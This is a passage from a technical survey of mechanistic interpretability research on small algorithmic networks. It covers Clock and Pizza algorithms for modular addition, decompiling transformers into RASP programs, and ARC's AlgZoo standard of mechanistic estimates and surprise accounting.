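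These measurements can only be made after training, because they require the frequencies of the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when a network will grok. Later experiments by Sager and colleagues also place the important changes between fitting the training data and generalising. Their networks fitted the training data by epoch 100 and reached 95 per cent accuracy on unseen pairs between epochs 1,250 and 1,500. In between, the share of neurons in effective use, by a measure based on the size of their outgoing weights, fell from over 99 per cent to around 60 or 65 per cent. It hardly changed afterwards.

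### The Clock and the Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the procedure of adding angles the Clock and argued that some networks use a different procedure. They trained transformers with $p = 59$, some with ordinary attention and others with constant attention, in which every head gave both inputs the same weight whatever they were.

In the Clock algorithm, attention performs the multiplication, because the attention weights and the values they multiply both depend on the input numbers. A head with constant attention can only add the two embeddings. In that case, according to Zhong and colleagues, the network uses the midpoint between the two points on the circle, which lies inside the circle, like a topping on a pizza.

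The midpoint lies in the direction of half the summed angle, or opposite to it. With $p = 5$ and frequency 1, both 0 + 4 and 1 + 3 equal 4. The midpoint is at 324 degrees for 0 and 4 and at 144 degrees for 1 and 3, on opposite sides of the centre. Doubling either angle gives 288 degrees, the position of 4. A network can approximate this doubling with absolute values, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$ and ReLU neurons can compute absolute values.

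The midpoint is closer to the centre when the two numbers are further apart on the circle, so the signal gets weaker. The two logit formulas differ by exactly this factor:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

In the example with $p = 5$, the factor for 3 + 4 is 0.81 at frequency 1 and 0.31 at frequency 2. For 1 + 3, the two values are swapped. A second frequency can therefore compensate when the factor at the first is small. With $p = 59$, the factor at a single frequency drops below 0.03 for pairs that are almost opposite each other.

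Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle of the embedding at a time. In a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. As predicted, accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between $a$ and $b$. With three circles, this network was 91.4 per cent accurate, while a network with ordinary attention was 100 per cent accurate.

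They also devised two measures for classifying networks automatically. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the first input's embedding and in the second's. The Pizza only uses the sum of the embeddings, so the responses should be the same. Distance irrelevance is

$$\frac{\text{average spread of the correct logit among pairs with the same } a-b}{\text{spread of the correct logit among all pairs}}$$

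Distance irrelevance is low if the difference between the inputs largely determines the correct logit, as in the Pizza algorithm. The network with constant attention scored 99 per cent on gradient symmetricity and 0.17 on distance irrelevance, while the one with ordinary attention scored 33 per cent and 0.85.

When Zhong and colleagues blended the two kinds of attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of ordinary attention rose. Wider networks needed a larger share to switch. Some networks near the switching point may combine both procedures, using Pizza for some circles and Clock for others. Gatmiry and colleagues cite this result as a precedent for their two classes of sorting network.

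These comparisons leave out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes circular embeddings as a robust regularity in studies of modular addition, but only 34 per cent of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer networks, and between 6 and 12 per cent of their deeper ones, passed the test for them. The test was strict, requiring the embedding's four main components to be almost pure waves. But some of the embeddings that failed formed lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain how those networks add.

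### One algorithm or two?

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that Clock and Pizza networks are variants of one algorithm. They look at what the MLP neurons receive before ReLU is applied. In the first layer, this input is close to

$$\cos(w a + \phi_L) + \cos(w b + \phi_R)$$

where $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ are offsets that each neuron learns. If the two offsets are equal in every neuron, then all the neurons of one frequency together carry just two quantities, $\cos(wa) + \cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wa) + \sin(wb)$. These are the coordinates of the midpoint, doubled, and over all pairs they fill a disc. If the offsets are independent, the neurons carry all four sines and cosines separately, and the pairs form a torus, the surface of a ring. The disc is a flattened version of the torus, which one gets by adding the coordinates for $a$ to those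 for $b$.

Neither case matches the Clock, in which attention would already have produced the angle of $a+b$ before the MLP. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues examined the neurons of one frequency in each of the Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, two dimensions captured more than 99 per cent of the variation, and the points formed a disc. In hundreds of newly trained networks, the offsets were also distributed very similarly under ordinary and constant attention. Only a network that received the two embeddings side by side, without attention, formed a torus.

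This is good evidence against a strict version of the Clock, in which attention does all the multiplying. Nanda and colleagues had earlier found products of sines and cosines in single neurons, but they measured the neurons after ReLU, which creates such products. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues measured the neurons' input before ReLU, so the two findings conflict less than they seem to.

The case for a single algorithm is weaker. Some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also received a term that depends directly on $a+b$, so attention does part of the combining. As a group, these networks differed strongly in gradient symmetricity from those with constant attention, although some individual networks overlapped. Flattening a torus into a disc also loses information. Pairs of opposite numbers that are separate on the torus all land near the centre of the disc, where their sums are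 hard to tell apart, so two networks with related geometry can have trouble with different inputs.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, propose a more abstract common algorithm, modelled on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which shows how remainders can identify a number. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder corresponds to a coset, a set of evenly spaced numbers such as 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the answer is the only number in both cosets.

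A neuron can respond to a coset in the same way. With a modulus of 66, a wave of frequency 11 has the same value at all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, which form a coset. With a modulus of 67, the wave has similar but not identical values at roughly evenly spaced numbers, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. They prove that for modulus $n$, a number of random frequencies proportional to $\log n$ is enough to separate the right answer clearly. The number of frequencies that networks learned grew roughly with $\log n$ under both kinds of attention. When exact cosets existed, as with 66, the networks also learned the matching frequencies more often than others.

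But this description is broad enough to fit both sides of the dispute. McCracken and colleagues themselves write that very different Clock or Pizza circuits could compute the features. Whether there are one or two algorithms then depends partly on how detailed the description should be, as with the two classes of sorting network.

Some of the disagreement is still open to experiment:

- **Varying the difference.** Keep $a+b$ fixed, change $a-b$, and look at one frequency at a time. The Clock predicts a constant correct logit. The Pizza predicts one that shrinks almost to zero for opposite numbers.
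- **Freezing attention.** In a network with ordinary attention, replace the attention weights with their averages over all inputs. If the network still adds correctly, the MLP can do the combining by itself. If it fails, the network needs the products that attention computes.
- **Looking for a gap.** Train many networks with intermediate kinds of attention. Two separate clusters would favour two algorithms. A continuous range would favour variants of one, especially if the offsets $\phi_L$ and $\phi_R$ predicted where each network falls.

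Goodness of fit alone cannot show whether a network uses the Clock or the Pizza. Sager and colleagues generated artificial logits from each formula and found that each formula explained 81 per cent of the variation in the other's logits. They therefore measured how much adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula improved the fit. The improvement was 19 percentage points for artificial Pizza logits but at most 0.12 points for their trained networks. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 in all of these networks, so by both tests none of them used the Pizza. This agrees with Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, who found a torus and no dependence on $a-b$ in networks that received their two inputs side by side, as these did.

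Sager and colleagues also showed that networks can use the same algorithm with different numbers of neurons. When they changed the training method so that every neuron in the first hidden layer received an equally strong learning signal, the number of neurons in effective use rose from about 154 to about 254 out of 256. The networks still used the same rotation procedure, and accuracy fell by about two percentage points. These networks were more robust to random deletion of neurons, but the ones that used fewer neurons later learned modular subtraction about twice as fast, largely by recruiting idle neurons.

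### Combining permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them, in which every combination can be undone. Another is $S_5$, the 120 ways of rearranging five items. Given two rearrangements $a$ and $b$, the network has to output $ab$, the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing $b$ and then $a$. Unlike in modular addition, the order matters.

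Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that networks solve such tasks with matrices. Mathematicians can assign a matrix $\rho(g)$ to every element $g$ of a group so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. Such an assignment is called a representation. The network would look up $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$, multiply them, and give each candidate $c$ the logit

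$$\operatorname{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c^{-1})\big)$$

where $c^{-1}$ undoes $c$ and the trace, tr, is the sum of the entries on a matrix's diagonal. The trace is largest when $c = ab$. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and the trace is $2\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, so the rotation procedure is a special case.

In a network trained on $S_5$, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the logits, and keeping only the part of the logits they explained lowered the test loss by 70 per cent. But networks with different random initializations learned different representations, in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality and against strong universality.

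In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander and colleagues (2023) studied networks trained on permutations in the same way. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander's group found circuits based on cosets and rejected the matrix account. Grouping the 120 rearrangements in $S_5$ by where the first item ends up gives five cosets of 24. A network that works out which coset contains $ab$ for each of the five items has identified $ab$.

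Two teams could disagree about such similar networks because the same evidence can fit both accounts. For the main representation that Chughtai and colleagues found, the trace equals the number of items that a rearrangement leaves in place, minus one. The logit of $c$ is therefore the number of items that $c$ and $ab$ send to the same place, minus one. A circuit that checks the destination of each item could produce the same logits. The entries of these matrices are also weighted sums of facts about coset membership, so finding $\rho(ab)$ in the activations does not show which account is right either. To find out, a researcher has to examine how individual neurons respond to $a$ and $b$ before the network combines them.

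McCracken and colleagues favor the coset explanation and try to extend it to modular addition. They conjecture that networks trained on any group learn cosets or approximate cosets. Their experiments cover only modular addition, and they rely on Stander and colleagues for permutations, so the conjecture remains untested on other groups.

### Matching brackets

With one type of bracket, a running total is enough to check that every bracket has a partner. With several types, a program normally uses a stack. It puts each opening bracket on top of the stack and, at each closing bracket, removes the top one and checks that the types match. After `( [ ]`, only the round bracket is left on the stack, so the next closing bracket has to be round.

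Wen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, trained two-layer transformers to generate balanced strings of brackets. The networks' attention typically did not show the stack-like pattern a researcher might expect, in which each position attends to the most recent bracket that is still open. For networks with a very simple first layer, they also proved that a balance condition on the second layer's attention is necessary and sufficient for the best possible predictions at any length. Stack-like attention is only one way to meet this condition, so a network can predict optimally without it.

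In the example above, the pair `[ ]` doesn't affect what may come next. A head could give it no attention, or it could attend to both brackets and add contributions that cancel. In the second case, the head's attention would be spread over irrelevant brackets, and someone looking only at the attention pattern might conclude that the head has nothing to do with matching.

Wen and colleagues use "myopic" to describe methods that examine one component at a time. Their warning about these methods also applies to sorting, where the number that receives the most attention is sometimes not the one the network outputs. They also applied the balance condition in training by adding a penalty for unbalanced attention, and the networks generalized better to longer strings.

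### Counting distinct symbols

In 2026 the Bau Lab published a puzzle about a network that counts how many different letters appear in a sequence of ten tokens, each a letter from a to j. The network has two layers of four attention heads, no MLP, no positional information and 9,600 parameters. It answered every test sequence correctly. The letters are interchangeable in this task, so one might expect the network to treat them alike.

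According to one solver's analysis, *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, the model divides them into four groups and handles each with a different head in the second layer.

| Letters | How the network counts them |
|---|---|
| b | A second-layer head attends to b if it is present and otherwise to the start token. The difference between the two outputs raises the count by one. |
| f | Another head does the same for f, with g, d or h as the alternative. |
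| a, d, g, h | Each first-layer head watches for one of these letters and marks nearly every later position once it has appeared. A second-layer head reads the accumulated marks near the end of the sequence. |
| c, e, i, j | Each first-layer head also sends one of these letters to the answer position. There the letter weakens the last head's attention to the start token, which normally pulls the count down. |

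A sequence that contains only b, a, h and c gets one from the first mechanism, two from the third and one from the fourth, for a total of four.

Ablations support this division. When the solver replaced a second-layer head's output with its average, the network got every count wrong if letters from that head's group were present and every count right if they were absent. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when the solver forced the third head to read the last suitable position, but fell to 0.2 per cent when it had to read the first one.

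The evidence comes from one network, and a network trained from a different random initialization might divide the letters differently. But it shows that a network can solve a simple, symmetrical task in a complicated, asymmetrical way. The rule "count the distinct symbols" predicts every output, but the four mechanisms can't be inferred from it. In sorting networks, by contrast, heads may divide the numbers between them, but each head still applies much the same rule to its share.

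### Choosing the right coordinates

Sorting is unusually easy to read from the weights because the network uses the ordinary order of the numbers, so a plain plot of the QK circuit shows the successor rule. The rotation procedure only becomes clear after a Fourier transform, which rewrites the weights as a sum of waves. Fourier analysis also works beyond transformers and simple MLPs. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes an image-generating network that adds numbers shown as pictures. The network also groks, and Fourier analysis shows periodic features that combine through the same trigonometric identities.

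Modular multiplication shows what can happen when researchers use the wrong transform. Networks learn it and grok, but earlier analyses found that they needed every frequency, which suggested a much less interpretable algorithm than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this to the choice of coordinates. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of some fixed number, and multiplying powers means adding their exponents. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are

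$$2^0 = 1, \quad 2^1 = 2, \quad 2^2 = 4, \quad 2^3 = 3$$

Modulo 5, 3 is equal to $2^3$ and 4 is equal to $2^2$, so 3 can be multiplied by 4 by adding the exponents 3 and 2 to get 5. The powers of 2 repeat every four steps, so an exponent of 5 is equivalent to an exponent of 1. The answer is $2^1 = 2$, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 5.

Arranging the numbers by exponent before taking the Fourier transform shows that the embedding uses only a few frequencies and that the neurons fall into clear groups, as they do for addition. In the ordinary order, the same weights look like a dense mixture of every frequency.

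## Can the learned procedure be extracted automatically as a program?

In most of the studies so far, a person had to think of a procedure before anyone could test whether a network used it. An automatic method would take a trained network and return its procedure as a readable program. To check such a method, researchers need networks whose procedures they already know. One way to get them is to start with a program and construct a network that carries it out.

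### Networks with a known answer

The compiler *Tracr* turns RASP programs into transformers. It determines which values each variable can take, then converts each elementwise operation into an MLP and each pair of `select` and `aggregate` into an attention head. It arranges these in layers so that every operation comes after the ones it depends on. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream. A program that sorts by rank becomes a two-layer network whose first head and MLP compute the ranks.

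The compiler records where it put every variable, so researchers can score an interpretability tool against that record. For example, a method for locating variables should find the ranks in the output of the first MLP.

However, *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) objects that most weights and activations in compiled networks are zero and that the networks' variables never share dimensions, whereas variables in trained networks probably do. A tool might do well on compiled networks by exploiting these properties and then fail on trained ones. The *Tracr* paper gives a similar warning and treats tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement.

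The same paper describes an attempt to make compiled networks more realistic by compressing the residual stream into fewer dimensions. Training could change only the projection into the smaller space, and the loss penalised any difference from the compiled network's output at each layer. The compressed sorting network was still almost perfectly accurate, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original ones was only about 0.8, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. The compiled network used a separate dimension for every possible rank, whereas the compressed one seems to have stored the rank as a single number. Even after this restricted training, the compiler's record no longer described the network exactly.

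Gupta and colleagues instead train new transformers to contain a chosen procedure. Their collection has 86 transformers, 85 based on RASP programs and one on a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2. They assign each part of a compiled network to a head or MLP in the new network, then use the causal test described earlier as a training objective. In both networks, they copy the activations of corresponding parts from a run on one input into a run on another, and penalise any difference between the networks' outputs.

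The objective still allows parts with no assigned role to affect the output. If the procedure is to compute $3x + 2$, for instance, an unassigned part may change the answer even though the assigned part passes every test. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swap the activations of unassigned parts and penalise any resulting error. They trained the 16 networks in their main set until each passed both tests on all the validation data.

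The resulting weights look much more like those of ordinary trained networks. In 11 randomly chosen cases, the effects of removing parts were also closer to those in ordinary networks than the effects in compiled networks were. The benchmark revealed a performance difference between tools that an earlier comparison had not separated. ACDC, which searches for circuits automatically, clearly beat one version of subnetwork probing, a rival method.

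This answers the objection about weights, but people or GPT-4 still wrote the programs, and ordinary training may produce different procedures. Weiss and colleagues, for example, found that transformers trained to sort did not fully match their rank program. A good score on the benchmark shows that a tool can find a procedure specified in advance, which may be easier than finding one that ordinary training produced.

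### Transformers built to be readable

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) restricted the transformer's design but left the procedure to be learned in training. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) describes the residual stream in this design as a set of separate variables, each with a fixed number of possible values. Training adjusts the probabilities of discrete weights, and the finished transformer can be converted directly into a program that people can read and run in a debugger.

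The restrictions make training harder. Friedman and colleagues report that their transformers can perform poorly on longer inputs, and that some of the programs are complicated and unintuitive. The method also cannot show what an ordinary transformer learns, since the restricted design may lead to different procedures.

### Decompiling an ordinary transformer

Huang and colleagues start with conventionally trained transformers that have the same general design as GPT-2. They first rewrite the whole network as a program, then remove the lines that have no effect and simplify the rest. Their variant of RASP keeps the numerical attention weights that softmax produces, whereas the original RASP only marks positions as selected or not.

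The first layer shows how the rewriting works. The vector at position $i$ is the sum of a token embedding $e_i$ and a position vector $p_i$. With $M = W_Q^\top W_K$, the attention score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ splits into four parts:

$$(e_i + p_i)^\top M\,(e_j + p_j) = e_i^\top M e_j + e_i^\top M p_j + p_i^\top M e_j + p_i^\top M p_j$$

Each part becomes one `select` line with its own table of scores. The table for the first part compares tokens with tokens and is the QK circuit. The head's output splits similarly into a weighted mixture of tokens and a weighted mixture of positions, which become two new variables.

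Later layers repeat this with every earlier variable, so the program grows very quickly. In a network with four heads per layer, a variable can skip the heads or pass through any one of them, and the result can then skip the MLP or pass through it. Each layer therefore multiplies the number of variables by ten. The program starts with two variables, token and position, and has 2,000 by the fourth layer. Each of the four heads in that layer compares every variable with every variable, which takes 4 × 2,000² = 16 million `select` lines.

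For a four-layer network that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the full program has 16,201,616 lines. Pruning leaves 3 lines, which compute the proportion of each letter in the string, use the proportions to set the logits, and apply softmax. For a one-layer network for the same task, pruning reduces the program from 56 lines to an equivalent 3.

Huang and colleagues avoid writing out all 16 million lines by starting with the connections between whole components and expanding only those that survive pruning. Each connection has a trainable gate that can replace its signal with a learned constant. Training closes as many gates as possible while keeping the output probabilities close to those of the original network.

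In the last step, they try to replace each remaining table or MLP with a simple operation from a library, such as attending to the previous position or keeping only the largest entry of a vector. They accept a replacement if the program still agrees with the network often enough. If they cannot replace a table, they push its entries towards zeros and whole numbers.

### The extracted sorting program

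The sorting network has one layer with one head and an MLP, and its embeddings have 256 entries. It trained on lists of up to 50 different numbers from a range of about 150. With the names changed, the extracted program is:

```
scores = select(query=token, key=token, table=A)
mix    = aggregate(scores, token)
choice = elementwise(mix, f)
logits = project(choice, identity)
output = softmax(logits)
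```

The first line looks up a score in the table $A$ for each pair of current and earlier tokens. The second turns these scores into attention weights and records how much weight each number receives. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, the program runs as follows, where the EOS token marks the end of the output.

| Current token | Where the attention goes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| SEP | Mostly to 4, the smallest number | 4 |
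| 4 | To the larger numbers, most of all 9 | 9 |
| 9 | To 10 and 15, most of all 10 | 10 |
| 10 | Mostly to 15 | 15 |
| 15 | Spread over many tokens | EOS |

This is the successor rule again. In each row of $A$, the scores are highest just above the current number and then fall. The third line applies a learned function $f$, which selects the number with the most weight in the mixture. If no number stands out, as happens after 15, $f$ outputs EOS. The fourth line passes the result on unchanged.

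Only the fourth line uses an operation from the library. The table $A$ has more than 22,000 entries and $f$ is still a learned MLP, so the five lines leave much of the computation unexplained. The method automatically identified which parts of the network matter and what they take as input, but a person still had to recognise the successor rule by looking at a plot of $A$ and examples of what $f$ does.

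The extracted program for copying a list without repeats, by contrast, uses only library operations and matches the reference procedure described earlier. Across all the programs Huang and colleagues publish, library operations replaced 34 per cent of the attention tables, 30 per cent of the output tables and 19 per cent of the MLPs.

The sorting program agreed with the network on 95 per cent of lists after pruning and 90 per cent after simplification. The second figure just meets the study's threshold for success. The lists had up to 150 numbers, so if errors were independent, about 99.9 per cent of individual predictions would agree.

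However, the final program also sorts only 90 per cent of lists correctly, while the network sorts at least 97.8 per cent in every range of lengths tested, so the network must be right in nearly all the disagreements. Simplification caused about half of the disagreements, perhaps because rounding the table makes close numbers harder to tell apart.

### Which networks yield a program

Huang and colleagues trained networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. For each task, they kept the network that generalized best to longer inputs. Networks generalized on eight of the eleven algorithmic tasks, and decompilation produced a program for each. No network generalized on the other three tasks, and decompilation failed on them: adding binary numbers, copying strings with many repeats, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s.

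The results were less clear-cut for 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. Networks generalized on 14 of these, and decompilation worked for 9 of those 14. It failed for the other 3, on which no network generalized.

One success was a four-line program for strings of brackets nested at most four deep. Attention can compute only proportions, but the input always has exactly one start token, so the proportion of start tokens serves as a unit of measurement. Another opening bracket is allowed as long as

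$$\#\text{open} - \#\text{close} < 4 \times \#\text{start}$$

This is the running total from the reference procedure for brackets, expressed in a form that attention can compute. The method also worked for maximum depths of 2 and 12 but failed for a depth of 3, although that network made no errors. A depth of 3 seems unlikely to need a fundamentally different procedure, so a failed decompilation is only weak evidence that no simple program exists.

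To check how much depends on chance, Huang and colleagues trained ten networks with different random starts for each of the eight algorithmic tasks.

| Task | Networks that generalized | Networks decompiled | Different programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Copying, no repeated tokens | 7 | 7 | 3 |
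| Reversing | 8 | 9 | 4 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The link between generalizing and yielding a program is therefore strong but not exact, since at least six of the 80 networks did one without the other. The threshold applies before the final simplification, and some of the published programs fall below it afterwards, including one for the interleaved strings that agrees with its network on only 80 per cent of inputs.

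Comparing programs can show similarities between networks that comparing circuits would miss. Pruning the ten networks trained to find the most frequent letter left seven different circuits, all of which gave the same program. This is possible because a program, unlike a circuit, does not record which head does each job. Programs are therefore useful for testing universality, since two networks may run the same procedure in different places.

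Decompilation can also show a procedure changing when accuracy does not. Huang and colleagues compared two stages of one network's training on copying lists in which no pair of neighbouring tokens repeats. The network copied almost perfectly at both stages. At the earlier stage, it compared the current token and the previous one separately and added the scores. By the end, its MLP combined three consecutive tokens into one variable, which made the procedure more complicated.

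### Short programs and longer inputs

In their RASP length-generalization conjecture, Zhou and colleagues predict that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a short RASP-L program. Their evidence came mainly from comparing tasks that have such programs with tasks on which transformers generalize. This comparison cannot show that a network uses the program, because the network might generalize for some other reason.

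Huang and colleagues find that many of the small networks that generalize contain a short program. They also prove that a restricted form of their language can express exactly the same functions as C-RASP, a counting-based variant of RASP that earlier theory had linked to length generalization.

In October 2026, Gatmiry and colleagues found two classes of sorting network, only one of which generalizes. This complicates the conjecture, because sorting has a short program. It suggests that the conjecture describes what tends to happen on a task and cannot predict what an individual network will do.

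All ten of Huang and colleagues' sorting networks generalized with one layer and one head, whereas Gatmiry and colleagues' single-stage networks, which have a second attention layer but do not need it to sort, did not. The training lists may explain the difference. Gatmiry and colleagues usually trained on 16 numbers out of 128, so only one in eight gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list was equal to 1. Huang and colleagues' longest training lists had 50 numbers out of about 150, so a third of the gaps were equal to 1. Their networks were therefore trained on more of the closely spaced numbers that fill long lists. Their wider embeddings may also have helped.

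Huang and colleagues' sorting networks had only one layer, so they could not have learned a two-stage solution. The close agreement between these networks across random initializations does not show that deeper networks would agree as closely.

A short program is not necessarily correct either. The extracted sorting program contains a learned table, and if the scores in that table are too close together, the same five lines will fail on long lists. Huang and colleagues tested a similar possibility on six networks that were almost perfect up to length 50 but failed on longer inputs. When they required agreement only up to length 50, three of the six could be simplified enough to decompile. Some networks that fail to generalize may therefore have learned a fairly simple procedure that works only at the training lengths.

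### Layer normalisation and network size

The rewriting is exact only if layer normalisation behaves like a linear operation. Normally it divides each vector by the standard deviation of that vector's own entries. Huang and colleagues replace this with a fixed scaling factor, learned separately for each place where normalisation occurs:

$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta \quad\longrightarrow\quad (x - \bar{x})\,\gamma' + \beta$$

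Here $\bar{x}$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the entries of $x$, and the other symbols are constants. Huang and colleagues defend the replacement by citing a 2025 study in which Baroni and others fine-tuned language models to work without standard layer normalisation and lost little performance. They also check the final program against the original network, so a bad approximation would lower the agreement score.

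The assumption matters most for interpreting failures. In the comparison of random starts, at least three networks satisfied it without generalizing. But in the main experiments, it failed for every algorithmic network that did not generalize, and for the five generalizing formal-language networks that the method could not decompile. A network that relies on normalisation might still have a simple procedure that this language cannot express, so Huang and colleagues also pruned these networks with normalisation left in place. Most still needed a large share of their connections, which suggests that the assumption is not the only obstacle.

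The networks in the study are small, with at most four layers, four heads per layer and 256 entries in each embedding, and each learned a single task. Pruning in stages delays the growth in the number of lines in the program, but it works only if most connections are unnecessary. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to reduce to a simple program, because its training data is so varied.

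### Extracting an exact algorithm

Agreement on 90 per cent of inputs leaves room for error that a proof would remove. Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, obtained such proofs for arithmetic, using a recurrent network. The network moves around a grid, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Its hidden state changes according to

$$h_t = A[x_t]\,h_{t-1}$$

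where the symbol $x_t$ determines which matrix to use. In one version, each column of the matrix holds probabilities that add up to 1. Keeping only the most likely entry in every column turns the network into a finite-state machine, a fixed table that gives the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.

Papazov and colleagues trained the networks on traces of schoolbook addition and multiplication. A network trained on 25 traces of binary addition, with numbers of at most three digits, learned to add numbers of 5,000 digits. The researchers proved that the extracted machines carry out the schoolbook methods exactly on inputs of any length. Their proof for the trained networks needs further assumptions, which they support with experiments.

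Extraction is easier here than in a transformer trained only on sorted lists. The network's design is close to a finite-state machine, and the traces contain every symbol read or written and every move, though not the internal states.

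## When is a small algorithmic network fully understood?

An extracted program can meet Huang and colleagues' 90 per cent threshold without explaining why the network goes wrong on some inputs, or how often. *AlgZoo*, a collection of small networks, comes with a much stricter standard. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to check whether AI systems are safe, released the collection in early 2026, during a debate over whether interpretability should aim for complete explanations or for partial ones with immediate uses.

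Each network has between 8 and 1,408 parameters and learned one of four algorithmic tasks. ARC has spent the most time on recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The largest network ARC believes it more or less understands has 32 parameters. It has also put substantial effort into a 432-parameter network but does not fully understand it.

### Explanations as estimates of accuracy

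In ARC's sense, explaining why a network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate, which deduces the network's accuracy from its structure. Measuring accuracy on a sample of inputs does not qualify, because it gives no reason for the result. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer (2026) gives the rule that one should never assume unseen behaviour looks like the behaviour one has seen.

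An example in *Competing with sampling*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), shows how strict this standard is. Suppose a network takes $n$ bits as input, and a rough analysis of its weights suggests an average output of 0. The network is then run on 100 inputs and outputs 1 every time. Sampling would give an estimate of 1 for the average. A mechanistic estimate would be $100/2^n$, because the runs establish the output only for those 100 inputs and the analysis gives no structural reason to expect 1 on the others. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", though, so borderline cases are a matter of judgement.

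A mechanistic estimate can also be poor. If a network chooses among ten positions, one could estimate its accuracy at 10 per cent without looking at its weights. ARC therefore judges estimates in two ways.

One is to compare the estimate's error with that of sampling, for the same amount of computation. If a network's accuracy is $p$, the expected squared error from $N$ random inputs is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

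For a network that is right 95.3 per cent of the time, estimating accuracy from 10,000 sampled inputs gives a typical error of about 0.2 percentage points, and using a million gives about 0.02. ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, given suitable advice about the network's structure. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

The argument for the conjecture is that a deviation too large to be chance must have a cause. Suppose a simple analysis predicts that a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 50 per cent of inputs, but the true figure is 49. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. The cause might be that several gates reuse the same inputs, and the advice can include this fact. Or perhaps only ten of the bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations. The advice can then list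 the ten bits, and the estimator can check every combination, which takes less work than sampling. These examples make the principle plausible, but ARC has not proved it.

Advice could also simply contain the answer. ARC's full version of the principle therefore requires one piece of advice to help with many randomly chosen questions about the network. For AlgZoo, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over the noisy copies. Without such a check, someone could guess 100 per cent accuracy without examining the network, and the error would be very small for any nearly perfect network.

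### Counting surprise

The other way to judge an estimate is surprise accounting. It adds the surprise of the coincidences an explanation relies on to the surprise that remains in the network's behaviour given that explanation. Surprise is measured in bits, and one bit is the surprise of a fair coin landing on a particular side.

The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* illustrates the method with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight true-or-false inputs, and its top and bottom halves each use all eight. It outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations, although its gates look random.

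| Explanation | Bits in the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a matching pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half also matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs, so noticing that the final gate is an OR removes more than half of the surprise. Checking the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits and removes barely more surprise than that. But together with the pattern of AND and OR gates, it shows that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and the final OR is too.

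ARC counts a network as fully understood when the total surprise is no more than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. The two match for the circuit, because ARC built in a pattern that randomly chosen gates would show in full only about once in $2^{23}$ cases. For a trained network, nobody knows exactly how much selection training applied. The number of bits needed to store the weights is an upper limit, but it may be far too high.

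### A network with ten parameters

All the second-largest networks have the same recurrent design. The hidden state starts at zero, and the numbers $x_0, x_1, \dots$ update it in turn:

$$h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W^{hh} h_t + W^{hi} x_t\big)$$

After the network reads the last number, its logits are $W^{oh} h_n$, one for each position. With $d$ hidden neurons and $n$ numbers, the three matrices hold $d^2 + d + nd$ parameters, so a network with two hidden neurons that reads two numbers has ten. Its task is to identify the position of the smaller number.

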